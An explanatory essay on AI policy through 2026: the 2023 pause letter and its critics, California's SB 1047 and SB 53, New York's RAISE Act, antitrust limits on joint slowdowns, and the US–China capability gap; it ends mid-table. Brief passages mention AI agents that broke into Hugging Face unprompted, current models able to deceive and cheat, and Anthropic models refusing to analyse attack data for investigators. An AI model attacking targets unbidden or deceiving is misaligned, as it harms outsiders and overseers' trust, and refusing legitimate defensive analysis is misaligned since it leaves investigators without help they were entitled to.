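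More than 31,000 people eventually signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be* that many of the signatories he knew probably agreed about little else.

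Some signatories had interests of their own. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* pointed out that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, later that year. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the limit stopped only OpenAI, while everyone else, including companies where signatories worked, could keep improving until they matched GPT-4. Critics of later proposals complained that safety rules protect the leading company, but a cap at the leader's own level lets competitors catch up.

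### The objections of spring 2023

Critics raised the China objection almost at once. On 30 March, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who asked whether anyone really thought the Chinese would stop if OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google did. The Center for Data Innovation, which Meyer called a reliably pro-Big Tech think tank, argued that the United States should speed up instead.

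Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the best-known version of this argument. He told the Australian Financial Review on 6 April that a six-month pause "will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. At the time, Schmidt chaired a group devoted to strengthening America's competitiveness in AI, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop AI ‘Guardrails’*. But he also said in the interview that things could be worse than people were saying, and he worried that companies would rush out products they did not understand. He wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails because too few people in government understood the technology.

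The signatories asked for a joint pause that included all key actors, but they did not explain how to bring in a Chinese lab or who would inspect it, so Schmidt had some reason to treat the proposal as unilateral. The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which is right if China was more than six months behind. Baidu had just launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, and investors were so disappointed that the company lost $3 billion in market value. One bad launch is a poor measure of how far behind a country is, but it hardly suggests that China was about to take the lead. Schmidt's objection is stronger against a longer pause, and the letter asked for "at least" six months, which a moratorium controlled by governments could far exceed.

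Other critics doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, called it "a terrible idea" because only governments could make companies comply, and he thought governments would set an awful precedent by halting technologies they don't understand. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, responded to calls to pull the plug by saying she was not sure "there is a single plug". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

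The institute suggested defining the limit by the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. That answers Mitchell's objection, but a government would still have to find out who was exceeding the limit. A contributor to the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, and that a halt by one company or country would favour the least responsible developers. *We’re not ready* similarly warns that if rules relied on people's honour, cautious people would drop out of AI development while the others raced ahead. This problem exists within one country, so it would remain even if China agreed to stop.

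In an online conversation in April, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a pause would stop useful work. Ng said a model better than GPT-4 would help everyone building tools for education and health care. LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He accepted regulation of products that reach the public, but not of research. Both men worked for organisations that benefit when AI spreads, though their argument doesn't depend on that.

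LeCun and Ng also thought the pause was premature. LeCun asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that did not exist. Ng doubted that six months would matter on what he expected to be a fifty-year journey to human-level AI. He also rejected the institute's favourite precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules after halting some experiments with recombinant DNA. He said those biologists worked with viruses that could escape, whereas an AI that outwitted billions of people was implausible for decades. The agents that broke into Hugging Face three years after the letter did nothing on that scale, but they showed that AI can attack outside targets without being told to, long before it reaches the level Ng had in mind.

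The objection about present harms came from Gebru, Bender and colleagues, whose paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was the first work that the institute cited. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) accused the signatories of fearmongering about imaginary digital minds while ignoring present harms, such as the flood of synthetic media. They wanted laws that force developers to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their systems produce. The institute replied that people could work on both kinds of harm. The two sides agreed that AI-generated content should be labelled and that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions. A campaign for those measures alone might have won all four authors' support, but it would not have needed a pause.

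Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, objected that the letter asked for too little. In the extracts collected in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said that he had not signed for this reason, although six months would be better than nothing. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He argued that people could not learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

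Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would track every advanced chip sold and lower the ceiling on training compute as methods improved. They would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, even at some risk of nuclear war. He answered the China objection by saying that America must show it was not seeking an advantage. Whether a country can pause alone depends on how long the pause lasts. A country with a year's lead can stop for six months alone, but nobody has a thirty-year lead, so a thirty-year pause has to be joint and needs very strong enforcement.

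### Why a pause might be followed by a jump

A more technical objection, the overhang, became prominent as the debate continued through 2023. Jeffrey Heninger explained the mechanism in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. With better methods added to better chips, it works like this:

1. Governments ban the training of more capable models for, say, five years.
2. Chip makers keep improving their chips, and researchers keep finding more efficient methods on small models.
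3. The ban ends, and developers can immediately use far more effective compute than anyone had before it.
4. Capabilities rise very fast until they are back near the level they would have reached without the ban.

People would then have only months to adapt to changes that might otherwise have taken years. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says the jump would happen "almost overnight" and would be larger after a longer pause. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* gave a numerical example. If chip makers release three generations in three years and each is four times better, the same money buys 64 times as much compute at the end. At that generous rate, six months would only double it. The overhang is therefore a minor objection to the pause the signatories proposed, though it would be a serious objection to a long one.

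*Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for a jump. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must be able to catch up with where they would otherwise have been. Governments could avoid the first by raising a ceiling on compute in steps. The second is doubtful because developers learn from each model they train. A team that has already completed a run of 10²⁷ operations will do better at 10²⁸ than a team that has been waiting. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would also reduce investment, infrastructure and the number of people entering the field, and money cannot replace all of those at once.

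Heninger looked for a comparable jump in other technologies and found almost none, apart from a partial one in land speed records. Readers of his post suggested the American navy. The great powers limited their battleships by treaty in the 1920s, and the United States built an enormous carrier fleet after the limits lapsed. Heninger found the data too unreliable to use, and another reader pointed out that America was by then at war and would have built ships anyway. The lack of examples is only weak evidence, because countries have hardly ever paused an important technology. A limit on compute might also push researchers towards more efficient methods that they now neglect, and some of these might work even better at large scale.

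The overhang objection and the China objection are in tension, because the same pause cannot lead to both a large jump in capabilities and a large permanent loss of the American lead. If American developers could quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause, they would also recover most of the lead they gave up. If they could only resume at their old speed, they would lose ground to China, but there would be no jump. An opponent of a unilateral pause can still hold moderate versions of both objections, and can fairly add that China might do damage while it was temporarily ahead.

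### What the companies did

No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented, according to Fortune (2023). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, soon said that AI was too important not to regulate, but Fortune reported that he did not support a moratorium. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought full compliance would barely have changed the pace of AI development. He pointed out in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that it was unclear whether OpenAI had started training GPT-5, and that labs could have spent the six months gathering data.

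Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, none of whom had backed the pause. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and professors at Chinese universities also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

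The one-sentence statement proposes no remedy, so a chief executive could sign it and still start a larger training run. Bender has complained that such warnings are good marketing. Marketing may explain some signatures, but not Hinton's, since he had just left Google, or those of academics with nothing to sell. The heads of three leading labs took the risk of extinction seriously and kept building AI, so the dispute is not simply between builders who think AI is safe and outsiders who think it is dangerous.

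### What the extra time was for

By September 2026 Amodei, one of those three, wanted to slow down. He still defended his earlier refusal, writing that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents, or deceive and cheat to any significant degree. Studying them to make later systems safe, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

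This conclusion is convenient for Amodei, whose company kept training models during that period. It is also close to LeCun's comparison to designing seatbelts before the car exists, except that Amodei thinks the technology that needs safeguards now exists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the same idea a mathematical form. Waiting has a cost, in his model, because people go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence could cure. Its benefit is that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Let *p* be the risk if developers launch today, *r* the yearly rate at which research reduces it, *m₀* the present yearly death rate and *m₁* the rate after a successful launch. Some delay increases life expectancy only if

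*p* > (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1/40, because the average person has about forty years left, and *m₁* at 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds. Waiting is then worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 19% if research cuts it by 10% a year, or about 69% if research cuts it by only 1% a year. In these terms, Amodei's claim is that *r* was tiny in 2023 and is large now. Bostrom expects *r* to be largest in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, when they can study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

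The thresholds depend heavily on whom the model counts. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was appalled that Bostrom considered only people alive today and did not ask whether they would consent to the gamble. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he told a critic who made a similar point that he would not endorse this narrow viewpoint as his overall judgement. Anyone who gives weight to future people should wait even when the risk is much lower than 19%, but even they gain nothing from waiting if research makes no progress.

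Amodei's question has an answer for half of what the signatories proposed, because a regulator can hire staff, and governments can learn to track chips and inspect data centres, without a powerful model to study. In May 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made this case for acting early, noting that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Mowshowitz valued the proposed pause almost entirely for its symbolism and the precedent it would set.

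Acting early matters more if the best time to pause comes later. If Amodei is right that dangerous swarms of agents could be months away, a government that starts designing inspections now will probably finish too late. In 2026 he was still asking companies to accept embedded evaluators, an arrangement that three years of preparation could have made routine. But governments could have done that work while companies kept training models, so the strongest argument for acting early supports building institutions in 2023. Pausing GPT-5 for six months would have helped only if it had made politicians act faster.

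### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. They fall into five groups:

- It comes too early and looks pointless, so people refuse to pause when it would help. Or nobody heeds the call, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warning lose credibility.
- Badly designed rules produce paperwork instead of safety. Work moves underground or to less careful countries, or into military programmes that the rules exempt.
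- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies the rivalry between countries. If they do sign an agreement, some cheat or accuse others of cheating.
- Campaigners turn to extremism, or the industry closes ranks and pushes safety researchers aside. A recession makes people more hostile to each other.
- The pause leaves the world exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Enforcing it requires an oppressive state, or it ends with an overhang, or it never ends.

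Supporters of a pause can answer that many items on Bostrom's list describe a pause that fails. If companies move abroad or armies keep training models, training has not stopped, and the remedy is a better agreement. States already control nuclear material without having become totalitarian, so controlling large data centres need not make them totalitarian either. Bostrom also gives no matching list of ways that racing ahead could go wrong. These are good answers to anyone who treats the list as proof that pauses are harmful. Bostrom does not, and says his analysis supports no particular policy. The answers are less persuasive about a real proposal, because governments have to choose among the agreements they can get. A supporter who answers every item with "then it was not a proper pause" protects the idea from criticism by defining a pause so strictly that it becomes harder to achieve.

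Nobody heeded the 2023 call for a pause and no catastrophe followed, yet the people who made it did not obviously lose their audience. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter. The letter did prompt prominent people to describe AI as a contest with China, but it did not start that contest. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, five months before the letter.

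## California's SB 1047 and the charge that safety rules protect large companies

The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted laws, and in August 2024 California's legislators passed a bill that would have given them part of what they wanted. Fortune (2024) described Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by State Senator Scott Wiener, as the first in the United States that would require developers of large AI models to test them for safety. The Assembly approved it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

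Although SB 1047 would not have required anyone to pause, it is a good test of the claim that safety rules protect the largest companies, because it set exact thresholds and the companies had to take sides in public.

### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed duties on a developer only if training its model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. A state agency could later have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would only have risen with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), estimated that 10²⁶ operations was roughly ten times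 what any existing model had needed, so the bill would at first have applied to no model on sale.

The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan before training began;
- assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
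- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the Attorney General could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

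Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill would hold large models to the same strict standards whether they performed trivial tasks or made critical decisions. He had an economic reason for caution as well, since by his count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

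Newsom's first objection was that the bill left small developers alone, which is what critics who fear regulatory capture want. Legislators cannot fully satisfy both him and those critics, because every exemption that protects a small company also leaves its models unchecked.

### Who took which side

The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and Meta opposed the bill. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI also opposed the bill in a public letter that August. Anthropic wrote in a public letter the same month that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, after legislators had adopted some of the company's amendments.

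Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's three sponsors. Another was the campaign group Economic Security California Action, which saw the bill as a way to hold large technology companies to account. The group regretted the lost chance in its statement on the veto, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

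Meta and OpenAI tried to stop SB 1047, which is strong evidence that the biggest AI companies did not design the bill to protect themselves. It is weaker evidence about what the bill would have done, because a company can dislike a rule that costs it money even if the rule costs its smaller competitors more, and a trade association speaks for members of many sizes. Anthropic's lukewarm support is also consistent with a narrower suspicion, that such rules suit one kind of large company. To judge that suspicion, it helps to identify the ways a rule could favour an incumbent and check each one against the laws.

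### The two laws that followed

Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

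New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026 that is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

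| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Money threshold | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue, for the main duties | $500 million revenue, for the main duties |
| Central duty | Hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
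| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How a rule could protect an incumbent

The most familiar argument is that fixed compliance costs give large companies an advantage. Suppose audits, lawyers and paperwork cost every company $5 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion.

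Thresholds remove most of this effect for start-ups. A company that trained a $20 million model would have had no duties under SB 1047. But the bill had no revenue threshold, so an investor-funded start-up with no sales would have had the full set of duties once it trained a $100 million model. Even then, the imagined $5 million compliance cost is a twentieth of the cost of a single training run. Computing is a far greater obstacle to a newcomer than compliance, and the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, was meant to reduce that obstacle. SB 53 revives the plan, though only if the state funds it. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would also have helped smaller competitors by requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and banning them from discriminating between customers, but legislators dropped those rules before the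 final vote.

The fixed-cost argument is stronger for companies just above a threshold. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. The same $5 million would be 130 times as large a share of revenue for a competitor with revenue of $500 million, and that competitor is more likely to threaten Anthropic than a ten-person start-up is.

Licensing could keep newcomers out more directly, since a company without a licence cannot sell. The June draft of SB 1047 came close to licensing, because from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The Assembly committee denied that the bill created a licensing system. In the final bill, the auditor reported once a year and the developer decided when to release a model.

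The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the regulator does not use it to judge whether the model is safe. A company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need to file one. But the regulator can add reporting requirements later, and established companies will have the staff to influence them. SB 1047 would have guarded against this by barring members of its nine-member board from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, though the board would have included someone from the AI industry.

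SB 1047's opponents had their best case on liability. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and change it. Under SB 1047, the original developer stayed responsible for fine-tuned copies unless whoever changed the model had spent more than $10 million doing so. The Assembly committee had doubted that any developer could make guarantees about such copies. It cited OpenAI's observation that a model's behaviour starts to change after about 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) of fine-tuning, while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion. By those figures, someone could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as it was first trained on.

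Unlike a company that sells access to a closed model, a company that has published its model's weights cannot watch how people use the model or cut them off. The final bill did not require developers to shut down copies they did not control, and it excluded harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Developers would still have had to consider, before release, what strangers might do after removing the safeguards. The burden would have been heavier for Meta, which gave away its Llama models, than for OpenAI or Anthropic, and the start-ups that relied on free models might have lost them.

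That is a real competitive effect, but it favours closed models over open ones, and large companies make both. It also doesn't show that the rule was wrong, because the rule was meant to deter the release of models that could help someone kill thousands of people. SB 53 and RAISE largely avoid the problem. Both require the developer of an open-weight model to disclose its safety work, but neither makes the developer pay for what other people do with the model.

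### Whether a pause would freeze the ranking

None of the three measures includes a pause, so they provide little evidence about whether a pause would keep today's leaders in front. That would depend on the pause's design. If every company stops at once, each keeps its place. If governments set a ceiling at the leader's level, as the 2023 signatories proposed, the others can catch up. If some companies get exemptions, they gain an advantage over the rest.

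In the opinion article *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, warned that exemptions from the international pause Senator Bernie Sanders had called for would favor large companies. He wrote that a government imposing a pause would have to define the banned activity, measure dangerous capabilities and decide who deserved an exemption, which amounts to a permit system. In his view, regulators would depend on the largest companies for technical advice, so those companies would help write the definitions. Mittal compared this with the "License Raj" of his childhood in India, when the state required permits for much of industry in order to restrain the rich, but big business learned to use the system to its advantage better than anyone else.

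The comparison is a fair warning about exemptions, but it applies less well to a pause that has none, or to one that restricts only a handful of frontier developers and leaves everyone else free to train models below the limit. Mittal also predicted that Americans would switch to Chinese models during a pause. If so, the leading American companies would be protected from domestic competitors but would lose customers to foreign ones, which is far from ideal for them. He favoured guardrails for the largest frontier models, and SB 1047 was an attempt to provide some.

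### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 the venture investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the charge against Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

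A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish a short report on it, disclose serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, although the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. Amodei added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. That is a good argument about start-ups that build products on Claude, but not about the few that train competing models.

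The Decoder described Anthropic as the only major AI company that openly backed SB 53. If the law protected large companies as a group, more of them would probably have backed it. Anthropic may still have gained an advantage over its competitors. The legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or inadequate. A company that already does this work loses little when the law requires it, while less careful competitors have to spend money to catch up. The advantage would be mainly over other large companies, and the public might benefit too.

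Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his government post. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Amodei defended Anthropic on X, writing that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then warned that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, like those at a DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, and would handicap the United States against China.

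Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, and conceded that big chains probably comply more easily. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so competition among restaurants can survive rules that might drive a third or fourth AI company out of business.

By then Anthropic had begun to ask for compulsory testing before release, and it is reasonable to worry that this would create a queue for approval. A company with several products on sale can wait three months, but a challenger with one model and a year's funding may not survive the delay. SB 53 and RAISE create no such queue. A testing law could limit this harm with short deadlines and an exemption for less capable models, and Anthropic supports the exemption.

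### The open-weights letter of July 2026

By July 2026 the dispute had moved to open-weight models. That month the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone could download, performed nearly as well as the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the model's release prompted American companies to defend open-weight AI, while some officials reportedly considered banning American businesses from using Chinese models.

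Microsoft organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI, which signed a little later. The signatories argued that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or depending on one supplier. They admitted that nobody can recall published weights or easily trace modified copies, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed one.

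The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that month supports the point about defenders. According to Mittal, investigators used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack because Anthropic's models refused to examine the data. One case does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

Most of the signatories stood to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computers to the companies that use those models. Many of the start-ups on the list build products on open models, and the investors own shares in the start-ups. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, because the company earns most of its money from closed models. The letter is also evidence against the view that big business as a whole wants to restrict open models, since some of the world's largest companies signed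 it.

Anthropic did not sign. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said the missing names were more interesting than those of the signatories. Another critic quoted by The Next Web said open weights competed with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy".

Amodei published a reply for Anthropic three days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which he called a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing to stop criminals or a foreign army. He agreed that open weights widened access and strengthened competition, at least for some uses, but disagreed that they would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argued that an attacker might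 quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

He asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

All three measures would also help Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and limits on distillation stop them from cheaply training their models on Claude's outputs. Seemingly neutral compulsory tests could disadvantage open-weight models, which would probably have to pass without their safeguards because users can remove them. A strict enough test could therefore effectively ban the most capable open models. Amodei responds that testing should decide the matter, and that new training methods may make open models safer.

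The London law firm Mishcon de Reya was unconvinced by the complaint about distillation, because AI companies had themselves faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It also observed that Anthropic sells to the American government and its defence agencies, so the company's worry is about the wrong state having powerful AI. Anthropic, however, refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control and says this costs it significant revenue, though the policy also makes Claude harder to copy.

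### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Anthropic and its competitors could try to avoid both legislators and queues by agreeing among themselves to slow down. In September 2026, the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, including Wiener, urged the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once and let third parties verify it. They argued that AI was advancing faster than governments could act. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) does not mention antitrust law, which may forbid such an agreement.

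Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. An agreement to train smaller models or release them later could look much the same to a court. Customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies would save billions of dollars they now spend competing with each other.

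Antitrust law also covers agreements about research. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have a better motive, but that may not help them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids led to unsafe buildings. The judges rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. Supporters of a joint slowdown believe something similar about AI.

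A court might still be more lenient towards a narrow agreement, such as one to delay a particular kind of training until an independent evaluator had checked it. But few executives would want to test the law when customers can sue for three times their losses. Companies can share safety research with less legal risk, and each is free to slow down on its own.

This is one reason people who want a joint slowdown ask for government backing. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, although that would not stop a private lawsuit. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies a defence in antitrust cases. A state can shield companies only if it has a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what they do, and a statement from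 five legislators meets neither condition. Congress could grant an exemption, or it could impose the limit by law, and companies would then need no agreement.

Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for regulation. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down and a company that wants protection from its competitors would therefore both ask the government for rules. Sacks cannot infer Anthropic's motive from the fact that it asks for them.

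## Kimi K3 and the size of the American lead over China

Kimi K3, the model that set off the dispute over open weights, also tested the second premise of the argument that a pause would help China, which is that China is close enough behind for the United States to lose its lead during a delay. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by Arena, an American company that ranks AI models. K3 also placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and cost 40% less than Opus.

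David Sacks said this was "how you lose the AI race" and blamed regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that Vinod Khosla, a venture investor who backed OpenAI early, blamed immigration policy instead. Gary Marcus compared the $1 trillion that American companies were investing in AI with China's spending, and wanted Congress to investigate.

The timing of the rules does not support Sacks's explanation. California's SB 53 was in force by then, but it requires large developers to publish safety documents and does not stop anyone from training a model. New York's RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The federal order of June suspended foreigners' access to two finished Anthropic models, which affected sales, not training. His remark makes more sense as a warning about future rules, since a small lead is easier to lose if American companies are slowed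 down. Whether such rules would endanger the lead depends on its size and on how much the rules slow development.

American investors had a similar fright in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because DeepSeek seemed to have come close to the best American models with far fewer chips. President Trump called the release a wake-up call. According to Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by Business Today (2026), R1 briefly matched the best American system that February. But the gap then grew again. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks, found that open models came closest to closed ones around the time of R1.

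K3 came closer to the American frontier than R1 had, but it did not close the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had chosen to publish. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, later put the gap at 95 days when Moonshot released the weights, compared with 130 days for R1.

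### How many months

Testers usually estimate the lead by scoring a Chinese model, finding the first American model that did as well, and counting the time between the two releases. They differ in which models they compare and which tasks they set.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) puts every model on a single scale by fitting an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task to the test results. It models the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triples the odds of success. In its spring tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times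 the odds of solving a given task.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares models only on cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, built for comparing models over long periods.

| Tester | Models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
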